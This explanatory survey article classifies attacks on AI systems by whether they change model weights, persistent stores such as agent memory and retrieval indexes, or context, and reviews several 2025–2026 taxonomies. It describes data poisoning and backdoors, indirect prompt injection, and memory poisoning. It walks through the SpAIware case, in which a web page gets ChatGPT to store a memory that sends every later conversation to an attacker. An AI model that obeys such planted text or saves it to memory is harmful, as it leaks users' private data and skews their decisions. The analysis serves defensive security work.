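# Classifying attacks on AI systems by the state they change: weights, persistent stores or context

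## What parts of an AI system can an attack change?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build products around these models, including chat assistants, coding tools, and agents, which let a model act as well as write, for instance by opening files or sending email. To make such a product misbehave, an attacker has to change something its outputs depend on. Security taxonomies usually sort attacks by the lifecycle stage in which they take place, which in the simplest version is either training or deployment. Some researchers instead sort attacks by what they alter, which requires a list of the things an attack can alter.

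An attack can change the system state, which is everything stored in an AI system that can influence its later outputs. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to any input. They include adapters, which are small sets of numbers added to adjust a model without replacing it. The context is the text and other input the model sees while it produces one answer, including the conversation so far. The system discards the context at the end of the session, which is one bounded conversation or task run. A persistent store is data outside the weights that survives the end of a session, such as an agent's memory, a searchable index of documents or a folder of skill files.

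Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. In their table, the context window lasts only for the session, an external store lasts across sessions, and the weights are permanent. "Permanent" is a little strong, since vendors do withdraw models.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose an employee asks a company assistant when expense claims are due. The software around the model first assembles a text called the context, which contains standing instructions from the vendor and the company, notes from earlier sessions, passages from company documents that look relevant, and the question. The model uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the context, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

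An agent can also output a request to run a tool. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how the surrounding program intercepts the request, runs the tool and appends the result to the context, after which the model continues. The context therefore comes to include text that nobody in the conversation typed.

Xu and colleagues write the output as a draw from P(X | θ, C), where X is the output, θ the weights and C the context. The formula has no separate term for a persistent store. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe an agent's memory as a store S with two functions: W turns material in the context into an update to the store, and R takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. Whatever R returns goes into C. So a store affects the output only through the context, and an entry that R never returns has no effect.

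In practice, AI systems often don't read what they have stored. Zhang and colleagues tested agent memory systems on 48 coding tasks linked to 19 shared histories of earlier work. Even with the best system, only 79% of the shared memory was retrieved in the first search of every related task. They also gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same file of rules under two names. It followed one of the rules in all four runs when the file had the name the program looked for, and in none of four runs under the other name, because in that setup the program never loaded the file.

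### Weights

Only the vendor runs the training that sets the weights, but outsiders can influence the weights because much of the training data is text that other people wrote. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights) on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Adding 250 malicious documents to the training data compromised models of every size, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents planted backdoors, which are behaviours hidden in the weights that appear only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. Commercial models can be much larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the constant number to them is an extrapolation, but the trend is evidence against the older assumption that an attacker must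 control a fixed share of the data.

Ordinary users contribute training data too. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the relevant setting is on, but by default it does not train on content from business workspaces.

The model uses its weights to generate every token. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes, as a problem for personalisation, that a single set of weights serves millions of users and has no parameter-level mechanism for telling them apart. The same property means that a harmful change to shared weights reaches every user.

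A vendor cannot delete a single fact from a model's weights as it can delete a row from a database. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found no system in its survey that could trace a behaviour to one weight update and reverse that update alone. Vendors do regularly retire whole models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes how the company retires older models, after which requests to them fail. Retirement need not destroy the weights. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, and has committed to preserving model weights. A flaw in archived weights does no harm while the model is out of service, but it comes back if the vendor returns the model to service.

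### Context

The user, the vendor and the company all write to the context, the latter two through their instructions, and so does whoever wrote a web page, email or document that the assistant opens. Dash and colleagues point out that a model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens, with no structural mark to separate instructions from data. Prompt injection attacks exploit this missing boundary by getting the model to treat data as instructions.

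Everything in the context is available for each answer, though Ding and colleagues cite work showing that models tend to underuse information in the middle of a long text. The context is lost when the session ends. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, for example, states that each session begins with a fresh context window. Material can also drop out during a session. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes agents whose short-term memory is a sliding window over the recent steps of one conversation thread, so older steps are lost. Claude Code can also compact a long session by replacing the history with a shorter version. It then reloads the project's main instruction file from disk, but an instruction that the user gave only in conversation may be gone.

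### Persistent stores

A retrieval index is a searchable copy of a collection of documents. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, converts the user's question in the same way, and puts the closest passages into the context. Microsoft builds an index for every organisation that uses its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, from the text files on the organisation's shared sites. Anyone who can add a file to such a site can in effect write to the index, and connectors also bring in content from outside sources. Microsoft adds new shared documents to the index daily and updates edited ones immediately. It shows users only results from files they already have permission to open, and it does not train its foundation models on the contents. Text in the index stays available until somebody edits or removes the file, or excludes the whole site from search.

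Agent memory is a set of notes that an assistant carries from one session to the next. ChatGPT can save a memory at the user's request or on its own judgement. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming has also drawn memories from past chats. Deleting a chat does not delete a saved memory that came from it, so a user who wants to remove a detail has to delete both. Claude Code keeps its own notes in plain text files and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file, whichever comes first, at the start of every conversation. Anthropic clears old session transcripts after a retention period, but the memory files stay until the user or the model edits or deletes them.

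An outsider who cannot open a user's memory can still get text into it, because the model writes notes about what it reads. Dash and colleagues distinguish four routes:

- an explicit instruction to remember something;
- a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant;
- the summary an agent makes when its context fills up;
- the agent's habit of turning a finished task into a reusable procedure.

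An attacker who uses prompt injection alone has to get the text into the context every time. With memory, one successful write is enough.

Instruction files and skill files are documents that an agent treats as standing instructions. People usually write instruction files by hand and share them with a team through the project's version control, and the agent loads the main ones in full when a session starts. A skill is a folder with instructions, scripts and other material for one kind of task. According to Anthropic's *Skills overview*, the agent loads skill names and descriptions at startup (roughly 100 tokens per skill), the full instructions when a task matches the description, and extra files only when the task needs them.

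An organisation's settings determine who can publish a skill, and an administrator may never have looked at them. According to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*, a skill that an owner uploads becomes available to everyone in the organisation at once. The usual default for Team plans also lets employees publish their own skills without review. An owner can instead require approval for each submission and each later version. This approval step is a write gate, a check that content must pass before it enters a persistent store or a training set. Published skills stay in the library until an owner removes them, even after their author has left the company.

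### One false sentence in four places

To illustrate the differences, suppose a vendor's model powers an assistant for 500 companies with 2,000 employees each, or one million users in total. Each company has one shared document index that other companies cannot search. Each employee has a private memory and holds 20 sessions a month, which makes 40,000 sessions a month per company and 20 million across the vendor. All sessions run on the same weights.

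Now take a harmless falsehood: "The Millbrook public library is closed on Mondays." The library is in fact open.

If the sentence appears on enough web pages, the vendor may collect it for the training set. Training adjusts the weights slightly rather than storing the sentence, so the result is at most a tendency to name Monday when the library comes up. A single copy may have no effect. If the tendency develops, any of the million employees who asks about the library can get the wrong day, and taking the web pages down afterwards does not change weights that have already been trained.

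Suppose instead that one employee types the error into a guide to the local area on a company's shared site. Colleagues who ask about the library get the wrong answer, because the assistant retrieves the passage into its context. Colleagues who ask about expense claims are unaffected, as is everyone at the other 499 companies. If the assistant instead saves the error as a note in its memory for one employee, perhaps after summarising a web page, only that employee's later sessions are affected. If an employee pastes the error into a conversation, the assistant repeats it until the session ends, and the next session starts without it.

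The employee sees the same wrong answer in all four cases and cannot tell from it where the sentence is. ChatGPT sometimes lists the personal sources behind a response, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor.

If the sentence is malicious rather than mistaken, the first three cases are poisoning, which means planting malicious content in training data or in a persistent store. The fourth is prompt injection if the sentence works as an instruction.

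### Durability, dormancy and blast radius

Durability is how long a malicious change keeps its influence if nobody removes it. Dormancy is the time between planting a change and its first harmful effect. People confuse the two because a long-delayed attack sounds like a long-lasting one, and Ding and colleagues warn that poisoned memory can activate long after the session in which it was written.

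The library note shows that dormancy and durability can vary independently. If the note enters an employee's memory store on March 1 and the employee first asks about the library on May 20, the dormancy is 80 days. The durability depends on how long the store keeps notes. The error may go on for years if the store keeps them indefinitely, but if it deletes them after 90 days, the error stops on May 30, ten days after it first mattered. Asking on March 1 instead would have made the dormancy zero without changing the durability. Both measures also apply within a single conversation. If an employee pastes the sentence at 9:00, asks about the library at 9:30 and closes the session at 10:00, the change has a dormancy of 30 minutes and a durability of an hour.

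A change's dormancy depends on when the right question or trigger turns up, and its durability depends on where in the system it is. A change that does harm must have lasted at least as long as it was dormant, but a short dormancy is no evidence about how much longer the change will last.

Blast radius is the number of users and sessions that one malicious change can affect. In the invented system, a change to the weights can affect at most one million users and 20 million sessions a month. The maximum is 2,000 users and 40,000 sessions a month for a company's index, one user and 20 sessions a month for a private memory, and one session for a context. The library sentence would fall far short of these maximums, since few people ask about Millbrook.

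The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, so it is hard to interpret without knowing that goal. Dash and colleagues measured an average rate of 50.46% across two agents, counting an attempt as successful if it got the attacker's text into long-term memory. The text does no harm until it is retrieved in a later session.

| Kind of state | Who writes to it | When the model reads it | When it disappears | Shared with whom in the invented system |
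|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor, through training; outsiders indirectly, through text in the training data | For every token of every answer | When the vendor retrains, replaces or retires the model | All 500 companies, one million users |
| Persistent store | Employees, administrators and the model itself; outsiders indirectly, through documents and web pages the assistant reads | At the start of a session, or when a search or a matching task brings the entry into the context | When someone edits or deletes the entry, or an expiry rule removes it | One company's 2,000 employees for the index; one employee for a private memory |
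| Context | The user, the vendor's and company's instructions, tools, and the authors of anything the assistant opens | While producing answers in the current session | At the end of the session, or earlier if the text drops out of the window | One employee, in one session |

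## Why does sorting attacks by training or deployment stop giving clear answers?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, so that the people who build, evaluate and govern those systems can use the same words. The edition numbered AI 100-2 E2025 is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). They classify each attack by five things:

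- the type of system, either predictive (such as a spam filter) or generative (such as a chat assistant);
- the lifecycle stage in which the attacker mounts the attack;
- the attacker's goal, such as making the system unavailable, making it give wrong outputs or extracting private information;
- the attacker's capabilities, such as control over training data or over documents that the model will read;
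- the attacker's knowledge of the system, from almost none to full access to the weights.

The stage is therefore one of five labels, but much of the sorting depends on it. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues call the split between attacks on training and attacks on a deployed model "one major division".

### Where the NIST taxonomy puts each attack

In the training stage, a model learns its parameters from data. For generative models, this usually means pre-training on a very large body of text, then fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower purpose. In the deployment stage, the model is in live use, either inside an application or through an interface that other software can call.

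Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as interference with a model during training. The attacker can insert malicious examples into the data or tamper with the model itself. The typical attacks on a deployed predictive system are evasion, in which the attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, and privacy attacks, in which the attacker queries the model to learn about it or its training data. In a deployed generative system, the attacker may be the user, or a third party who plants instructions in something the model will read, which is called indirect prompt injection.

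The taxonomy also classes tampering with retrieved documents as indirect prompt injection, under the name "knowledge base poisoning". The name is awkward because the glossary ties poisoning to the training stage, and this attack happens after deployment. The placement has some logic, since the attacker edits a resource that the model reads at runtime and leaves the weights unchanged. But according to the glossary, retrieval also lets people modify a system's internal knowledge without retraining it, and an attacker can do the same. One attack in the taxonomy serves several different goals with a single planted document.

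The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues barely covers agent memory. They mention it as a feature that agents may have, but their index of attack types has no entry for poisoning it. They do describe research on agent security as being in its early stages, and the taxonomy dates from March 2025.

Vassilev and colleagues also acknowledge some overlap between the stages. Among attacks on predictive systems, they write, only backdoors require the attacker to control some of the later inputs as well as some of the training data, since the trigger has to appear in an input. An availability attack can start in either stage, although "its impacts are typically experienced at deployment time". Neither overlap is much of a problem for the scheme, since each step of the attack still has a clear date. The stage records when the attacker acted, which can be long before anyone notices harm.

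### A classifier that never changes after release

Sorting attacks by training or deployment made sense for a model that its developer trained once and then froze. For example, a spam filter computes a verdict f(x) for each email x. Training on labelled emails fixes f, which stays the same after release.

Before training, an outsider can slip bad examples into the labelled set, which changes the filter f and may affect any later verdict. After release, the attacker can only change an email. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual formulation, in which the attacker looks for a small change r to an email x such that f(x + r) differs from f(x). The filter misjudges that email, but its other verdicts don't change.

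For this system, a defender who knows the stage of an attack can work out almost everything else they want to know. A training-time attack changes the weights, lasts until the developer retrains, and can affect everyone who uses the filter. A deployment-time attack changes one input and has no effect on the next, so an attacker has to send a successful trick again each time. Defenders can also reasonably concentrate their work against poisoning before release, by cleaning the training data and inspecting the finished model, because nothing enters the weights afterwards.

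The reasoning assumes that all learning happens before deployment and that everything learned is stored in the weights. The frozen spam filter meets both conditions, but an assistant with a memory meets neither, because it stores what it learns after deployment outside its weights. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find the same two assumptions in older research on continual learning, the study of models that learn from a sequence of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. They regard the assumptions as design choices of the setting in which the field developed, not as requirements.

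### Models that learn from live input

The first condition failed long before chat assistants became common. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and updated it in real time from its conversations. Users poisoned it within 24 hours, and the company took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious emails would get through. Others submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, to make it misclassify that family.

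Vassilev and colleagues classify all three incidents as poisoning, which places them in the training stage. They also write that the attackers "crafted poisoned samples after an initial model release". Both statements can be true if "training" means an activity that a vendor may carry out at any time, rather than a period that ends at release. Under that definition, the Gmail filter was in training and in deployment at once, because it both classified and learned from every email it received.

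The same thing can happen with less public systems. Operators of industrial plants use detectors that monitor sensor readings for signs of an attack, and they often retrain them on readings from normal operation because a plant's signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates a corrupted sensor's signals while the operators are collecting that data can train the detector to miss a real attack later.

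Rosenberg and colleagues classify a closely related case the opposite way. Suppose a network monitor continually updates its model of normal traffic. If an attacker disguises malicious traffic well enough to pass, the monitor learns that traffic as normal, and similar attacks become harder to detect. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the attack combines the training and inference phases, but they call it an inference attack. They reason that the poisoning is usually a by-product, not the attacker's main aim, and that even when it is intended, it usually works only if the evasion works.

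Those reasons make sense for a survey that groups attacks by technique, but the label is a poor guide for whoever runs the monitor. Blocking the disguised traffic ends the evasion but leaves the monitor's altered model of normal traffic in place. The label also fits poorly with the survey's own record of how much access an attacker has to the training set. Poisoning requires permission to add or modify examples. When a monitor learns from whatever traffic it accepts, anyone who can get traffic accepted has permission to add examples.

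The Gmail attackers and the network attacker both got their own input into the training data of a live system. Sorting by stage puts one attack under training and the other under inference, but they differ mainly in the attacker's goal, which a defender often cannot know.

Newer methods make the stage at which an attack happens an even poorer guide to what it changes. Hou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of computation after release by whether their effects persist. A model may search, or sample several answers and compare them, to improve its reply to one query, and this usually leaves the system unchanged. In inference-time continual learning, the system updates its weights or some other writable state, so earlier inputs influence later behaviour. In one method they describe, TTRL, the model samples its own answers to unlabelled questions, treats the majority answer as correct, and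 trains on the result. Another, Reflexion, leaves the weights alone and stores the agent's reflections on its performance in a memory.

Hou and colleagues write about how systems improve, not about attackers, but their point extends easily to attacks. If a system learns from the questions people ask it, anyone who can ask a question can change the system, including an attacker.

### Adding a third stage

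Dividing the lifecycle more finely might help. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) uses three timings as a secondary way of sorting attacks. Training-time attacks modify the data or the optimisation process. Inference-time attacks use crafted queries to manipulate outputs or extract information. Deployment-time attacks target system updates, configurations and the points where a model connects to other software.

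Their table marks when each of ten categories of attack can take place, and six of them have two timings. Five count as both inference-time and deployment-time attacks: jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safety restrictions), training data extraction, model extraction, model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) and membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training set). The sixth, watermark removal, counts as both training-time and inference-time.

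Wang and Luan record when an attack can happen, and many attacks can happen at more than one time, so a double mark is not a mistake. But the deployment column doesn't separate any attacks from those at inference, because all five attacks marked under deployment are also marked under inference. Model extraction is even an example in the definitions of both deployment and inference.

The table is weaker evidence against sorting by stage than it first appears, even though six of its ten categories are marked under both training and deployment. Four of those six are attempts to extract information from a system, which need not change it. Data poisoning and harmful fine-tuning, the categories that clearly do change the weights, are each marked only under training.

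Harmful fine-tuning, which means training a model on data that weakens its safety behaviour, is hard to assign to one stage. In the experiments that Wang and Luan report, the model first receives safety training, and a user then fine-tunes it for another task on data that includes harmful examples. The vendor may already consider the model finished while the user is still training it. Vassilev and colleagues observe that different organisations often carry out data collection, training, deployment and application development for generative AI, so two companies can correctly give different answers about which stage the same model is in.

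The table has no row for indirect prompt injection or for poisoning a retrieval index or an agent's memory. Dividing the timeline into more stages isn't enough to classify these attacks, because someone still has to decide which stage a stored document belongs to.

### Sorting by the place of intervention

Japan's AI Safety Institute reorganised its own catalogue of attacks in April 2026. The second edition of AISI Japan's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) lists 12 types of attack, which it arranges for the first time by four "attack surfaces", the places where an attacker intervenes:

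- Training covers the datasets, the training programs and any inputs that a system uses for continuous learning.
- Model covers the inside of a trained model, including its files, its weights and the interfaces for updating it.
- Input covers what the model receives during use, including user prompts, sensor readings and internal or external knowledge.
- Output covers the answers, scores or images that the model produces.

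Under this scheme, an email that Gmail's filter learns from belongs to the Training surface, even if it arrives years after release. Harmful fine-tuning falls under Model, along with pruning and other manipulation of a trained model, whether or not the vendor considers training finished.

The new arrangement is less helpful for attacks on stored text. In this edition, AISI Japan added knowledge poisoning to the catalogue, describing it as the injection of data into internal knowledge such as a retrieval index, and put it under Input next to prompt injection. A user's prompt and a document in a company index both reach the model as input, but the prompt is gone when the session ends, while the document remains. The catalogue notes that prompt injection can corrupt a system's internal data, but it lists that corruption as an impact of the attack, which doesn't affect how the attack is sorted.

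The table below applies the three schemes to six attacks. The last column gives the part of the system state that each attack changes.

| Attack | Vassilev and colleagues | Wang and Luan | AISI Japan | State changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious documents in the original training data | Training | Training | Training | Weights |
| Malicious emails to a filter that keeps learning | Training | Training | Training | Weights |
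| Harmful fine-tuning of a released model | Training | Training | Model | Weights |
| Planted instruction in a web page, read once | Deployment | No row | Input | Context |
| Planted document in a retrieval index | Deployment | No row | Input | Persistent store |
| False note in an agent's memory | No entry; nearest is indirect prompt injection | No row | No separate type; nearest is Input | Persistent store |

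### One label for a session and for a season

Sorting attacks by stage works quite well in the upper half of the table, provided that "training" includes every later update. In the lower half, "deployment-time" is too broad, because it covers every attack that leaves the weights alone, whether the change disappears in minutes or stays for months.

Suppose the assistant from the library example opens a web page with a planted instruction on March 1. In one case, the instruction distorts a single answer and disappears when the employee closes the session. In another, the assistant also saves it as a note in that employee's memory, which keeps notes for 90 days. The attacker, page, date and stage (deployment) are the same in both cases. At 20 sessions a month, the saved note is available to about 60 later sessions.

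*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned text through different memory systems over many sessions, shows that a single poisoned observation can influence behaviour in later sessions. The effect varies greatly between systems.

Memory poisoning also appears to be in use outside the laboratory. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Defender security team identified 31 companies in 14 industries using it over 60 days. The 60 days are how long Microsoft watched, so they don't show how long any poisoned entry lasted. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI, now lists memory poisoning as a separate technique.

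The shared label matters more because the same defences don't work on both kinds of attack. Dash and colleagues tested existing prompt-injection defences against memory poisoning and found that the defences fail. They attribute this to differences in how the two attacks appear and persist. In response, some researchers have proposed schemes that sort attacks by what they change or how long the change lasts, while others see good reasons to keep the stage as well. If a security team records only the stage, it will make the same entry, "deployment-time, March 1", for a problem that ended with the session and for one that will still be in the employee's memory in late May.

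## What have researchers proposed instead?

In 2026 several research groups published schemes that classify attacks on AI systems by more than the lifecycle stage. Six of these schemes bear on what an attack changes. Some sort attacks by the part of the system the attacker alters, and others by how long planted material waits or how it gets back to the model. SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT's memory, is a good test case for all six because it started on a web page, left something in a persistent store and kept working in later conversations.

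### The SpAIware attack

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app, in 2024. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red, describes it. The attack begins when the user asks ChatGPT to read a web page or document that the attacker controls. Text in it gets ChatGPT to save a memory containing an instruction to send the attacker everything the user types and everything ChatGPT replies. ChatGPT brings its memories into each new conversation, so the leak continues after the user closes the chat.

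The attack needed two weaknesses. Outside text could write to ChatGPT's memory, and the macOS app still had a data-leak route that OpenAI had closed in the web version in December 2023. Rehberger reported the memory weakness alone in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security one. In June Rehberger sent a demonstration that combined the two, and OpenAI fixed the app in September. According to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024), OpenAI had extended memory to its free and paying users in early September, so many of them had it for only a few weeks before the fix.

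OpenAI's fix blocked the route for sending data out of the app, but at the time of Rehberger's post a website could still store memories. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* shows that the same weakness can be used to plant a memory that stops ChatGPT from working for a user across chat sessions. Such memories stay until the user removes them by hand. The security company Tenable later found a way to plant memories through ChatGPT's search tool, and its *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* lists the flaw as unpatched.

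In the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, SpAIware is a deployment-stage attack on a generative system. The attacker controls a document that the model will read and wants to extract private information, and the nearest type of attack is indirect prompt injection. These labels are correct, but they would also fit an attack that leaked one conversation and ended with that conversation. The taxonomy has no label for the saved memory, the part of the attack that OpenAI's fix didn't prevent.

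### Changing the weights or changing the context

Xu and colleagues argue that any technique that changes an agent's output changes either θ, the weights and other learned parts of the system, or C, the context. Their paper is about how agents learn, and attacks are only one part of it. They withhold stored text to distinguish an agent that has learned something from one that has only written it down. If the ability disappears, the weights never changed. They compare the stored text to a diary, which helps its owner only when the owner reads it.

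The same test works on a compromised system. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't use memory, so the SpAIware instruction has no effect in them, but a backdoor in the weights would still be there.

Xu and colleagues also divide memory into four types, according to where it is kept:

| Type | Where it is | How long it lasts | What updates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Context window | One session | The model, as it generates text |
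| Episodic | External store | Across sessions | Operations that read and write entries |
| Semantic | Weights | Permanently | Pre-training |
| Experiential | Weights, adapters or other learned parts that change after release | Durably, sometimes for a limited scope | Fine-tuning, continual learning or training during use |

Few widely deployed agents use the experiential type, according to Xu and colleagues. A filter that keeps learning from live email would belong to this type, though the stage-based schemes had trouble placing it.

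For SpAIware, the four types are more useful than the two-way split. Xu and colleagues count retrieved documents, skill files and ordinary prompts as changes to C, because they all reach the model through the context. That makes a planted memory the same kind of change as an instruction the model reads once, so the split has the same problem as "deployment-time". The table separates the two, since SpAIware belongs in the episodic row and an injection that ends with the session belongs in the working row.

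The separation also matters to their security argument about agents that automatically save what they read. If each contact with outside content has a probability p of leaving a poisoned entry that the agent may later retrieve, the probability of at least one such entry after N contacts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand, an agent that has read 1,000 outside documents has a 63% chance of holding at least one. The formula assumes that the contacts are independent and that nobody detects or deletes poisoned entries, so Xu and colleagues present it as a stylised model, not an estimate of real risk.

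Poisoned content has to get through a separate training process to reach the weights, but the researchers don't conclude that weights are the safer place. If a developer trains on an agent's accumulated notes, poisoned notes can reach the weights too.

### Seven layers and four delays

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects to taxonomies that sort by type of attack, such as jailbreaking or poisoning. Two attacks of the same type can need different defences, so the type doesn't tell a designer where to put a control. Chu also objects that existing surveys treat attacks as instantaneous events. The proposed replacement, the Layered Attack Surface Model, divides an agent into seven layers:

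- Foundation is the trained model.
- Cognitive covers the agent's planning and reasoning.
- Memory covers what the agent stores and retrieves.
- Tool Execution covers the results that come back from browsers, code interpreters and other tools.
- Multi-Agent Coordination covers messages between agents.
- Ecosystem covers the packages, tool servers and model files that a developer installs.
- Governance covers the logs and oversight through which people hold the system to account.

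Chu counts two parts of an agent as separate layers if each has its own trust boundary and its own kinds of defence, and argues from this that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another.

Chu's layers do not correspond to kinds of state, so an attack's layer is not enough to identify what the attack changed. Chu files both jailbreaks and backdoors under Foundation, although a jailbreak changes only the context and a backdoor changes the weights. Model backdoors also appear under Ecosystem, since a developer may install a model that somebody has already tampered with. Sleeper agents, models trained to behave well until a trigger appears, come under Cognitive.

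Chu crosses the layers with four classes of "temporality", which depend on the gap between planting a payload and its harmful effect:

- T1: both happen in the same call to the model.
- T2: the effect comes later in the same session.
- T3: at least one session boundary lies between them, and the payload waits in persistent memory.
- T4: the gap has no fixed relation to sessions. In one variant, T4b, the payload waits in the weights or an installed component until a trigger appears. In the other, T4a, there is no payload, and the agent drifts towards harmful behaviour through long exposure to biased material.

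This gap measures dormancy, not durability. If an assistant saves the false note about the Millbrook library and the employee asks about the library ten minutes later in the same session, the attack falls in T2, even though the store will keep the note for 90 days.

SpAIware has the same mismatch. The planted instruction has no built-in delay, so a user who opens a new chat a minute after reading the page is already leaking messages. Chu's definitions place the attack in the Memory layer and in T3 because the memory crosses a session boundary. The attack can be dormant for just one minute, but it lasts until the user deletes the memory. Microsoft (2026) gives a hypothetical example of the opposite pattern. An executive clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, and the assistant quietly saves a preference for one cloud provider. Nothing happens until the executive asks, weeks later,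 which provider to choose. Microsoft also reports numerous real attempts to plant recommendations in this way.

*The Chronos Vulnerability* (Narayan, Singh and Baskar, 2026) more openly conflates the two measures, how long an attack lasts and how soon it activates. It describes prompt injection as brief and immediate, and memory poisoning as lasting indefinitely and activating weeks or months later. SpAIware fits neither description fully, because it lasts indefinitely but activates almost at once.

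Chu's classes also depend on more than time. Under the rules for coding papers, T3 requires a write to persistent memory, and T4 requires either that the payload be in the weights or training data, or that there be no payload. A backdoor whose trigger appeared in the first session after release would still be T4b. In effect, the classes run from the context through the persistent store to the weights, although their names suggest a delay.

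Chu's survey sorts 116 papers into the grid, which gives 144 entries because some papers count in more than one cell. Of those entries, 63 are in T1, 42 in T2, 21 in T3 and 18 in T4. Chu coded every paper alone, did not measure agreement with a second coder, and does not claim that any cell count is accurate to better than one paper. An error of one paper in every cell would not reverse the lean towards fast attacks, since T1 and T2 together have 105 entries and T3 and T4 have 39. The same error matters much more in cells that hold only one or two papers.

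Chu's conclusion that no benchmark tests T3 or T4 attacks is harder to accept, because the survey describes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of eight ways to plant backdoors, and counts it among the T4 papers. Some benchmarks now follow poisoned text across sessions, so the gap in T3 has begun to close.

### How planted text gets back into the context

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) both borrow their categories from older kinds of computer security. They draw nearly the same distinction between two ways stored text can return to the model.

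Xie and colleagues borrow from cross-site scripting, an attack in which a website delivers an attacker's code to other people's browsers. In the stored form, the website saves the code, for example in a comment, and each later visitor's browser runs it. The attacker acts once and need not be present when the harm occurs. Xie and colleagues call the equivalent attack on an agent "cross-session stored prompt injection". An attack qualifies if the planted influence survives the session, enters the context of a later one, and shifts what the agent says or does there towards the attacker's goal.

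Their reason for a new category is that researchers usually divide prompt injection into direct and indirect, according to who supplies the text. Either kind can end with the session or outlast it, so the path by which text arrives gives no information about how long it will matter. Xie and colleagues describe each stored attack along four dimensions:

- the source, which can be user input, outside content or material from a tool;
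- the persistence channel, which can be the agent's memory, files, or data that a connected tool or application keeps;
- the way back into the context, which can be direct loading, retrieval, or the opening of a file or running of a tool;
- the objective, which can be to change the facts the agent relies on, its preferences or its actions.

The channel and the way stored text returns to the context need separate entries, because stored text has no effect until the system brings it into the context. In the researchers' benchmark, text that the system loaded directly always returned to the context, while text that depended on retrieval returned about half the time.

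In SpAIware, the source is outside content, the channel is the agent's memory, the attack returns by direct loading, and the objective is to change the agent's actions. Xie and colleagues cite it as an earlier example of persistent compromise through memory. They also point out that their category can be used alongside older names. SpAIware is an indirect prompt injection by its source, memory poisoning by what it corrupts, and a stored prompt injection by how it moves across sessions.

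Brodt and colleagues compare attacks on language-model applications to malware. They use the term "promptware" for prompts that act like malicious programs, and they adapt the kill chain, a model that security teams use to break an intrusion into stages. Their version has seven stages:

1. initial access, through prompt injection;
2. privilege escalation, through a jailbreak;
3. reconnaissance, in which the prompt gets the model to reveal what the application can reach;
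4. persistence;
5. command and control, in which the attacker sends new instructions to a compromised application;
6. lateral movement to other users or systems;
7. action on the attacker's objective.

An attack can skip stages or combine them. In a shorter article, also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) explain why persistence needs its own stage. They write that an attack that disappears after one interaction is a nuisance, while one that persists compromises the application for good. "For good" is too strong for SpAIware, which a user can end by deleting one memory if they know it is there.

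Brodt and colleagues divide persistence into two types. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the malicious text sits in an email, document or calendar invitation and returns only when the application fetches that item. In retrieval-independent persistence, it sits in a memory feature whose contents the application adds to every conversation. They analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded some form of persistence in 17. Nine of these are retrieval-dependent and six, including SpAIware, are retrieval-independent. Of the other two, one persists in a code repository and one only within a session. None of the three cases from 2023 shows any persistence.

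The two forms differ in how often the text is active, not in how long it is stored. A poisoned document may remain on a shared site for years and be retrieved only twice, while a memory that the user deletes after a week may have been present in every conversation that week.

The retrieval-independent form guarantees that the text is in the context, but the model may still ignore it, so Brodt and colleagues go too far in writing that this form guarantees reactivation. When they compare prompts with other kinds of injected code, they themselves note that a model's response to a prompt varies, whereas a browser runs a script predictably. The same caution applies to Xie and colleagues' analogy with cross-site scripting.

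Neither scheme covers changes to the weights. Brodt and colleagues define promptware as manipulating a model while it is producing output. Xie and colleagues include memories, retrieval stores, files and databases in persistent state, and they assume an attacker who can use only the system's ordinary interfaces.

### What the changed file is for

The remaining two schemes focus on agents that run on the user's own machine and keep their state in ordinary files. Both subdivide persistent stores according to what each file does.

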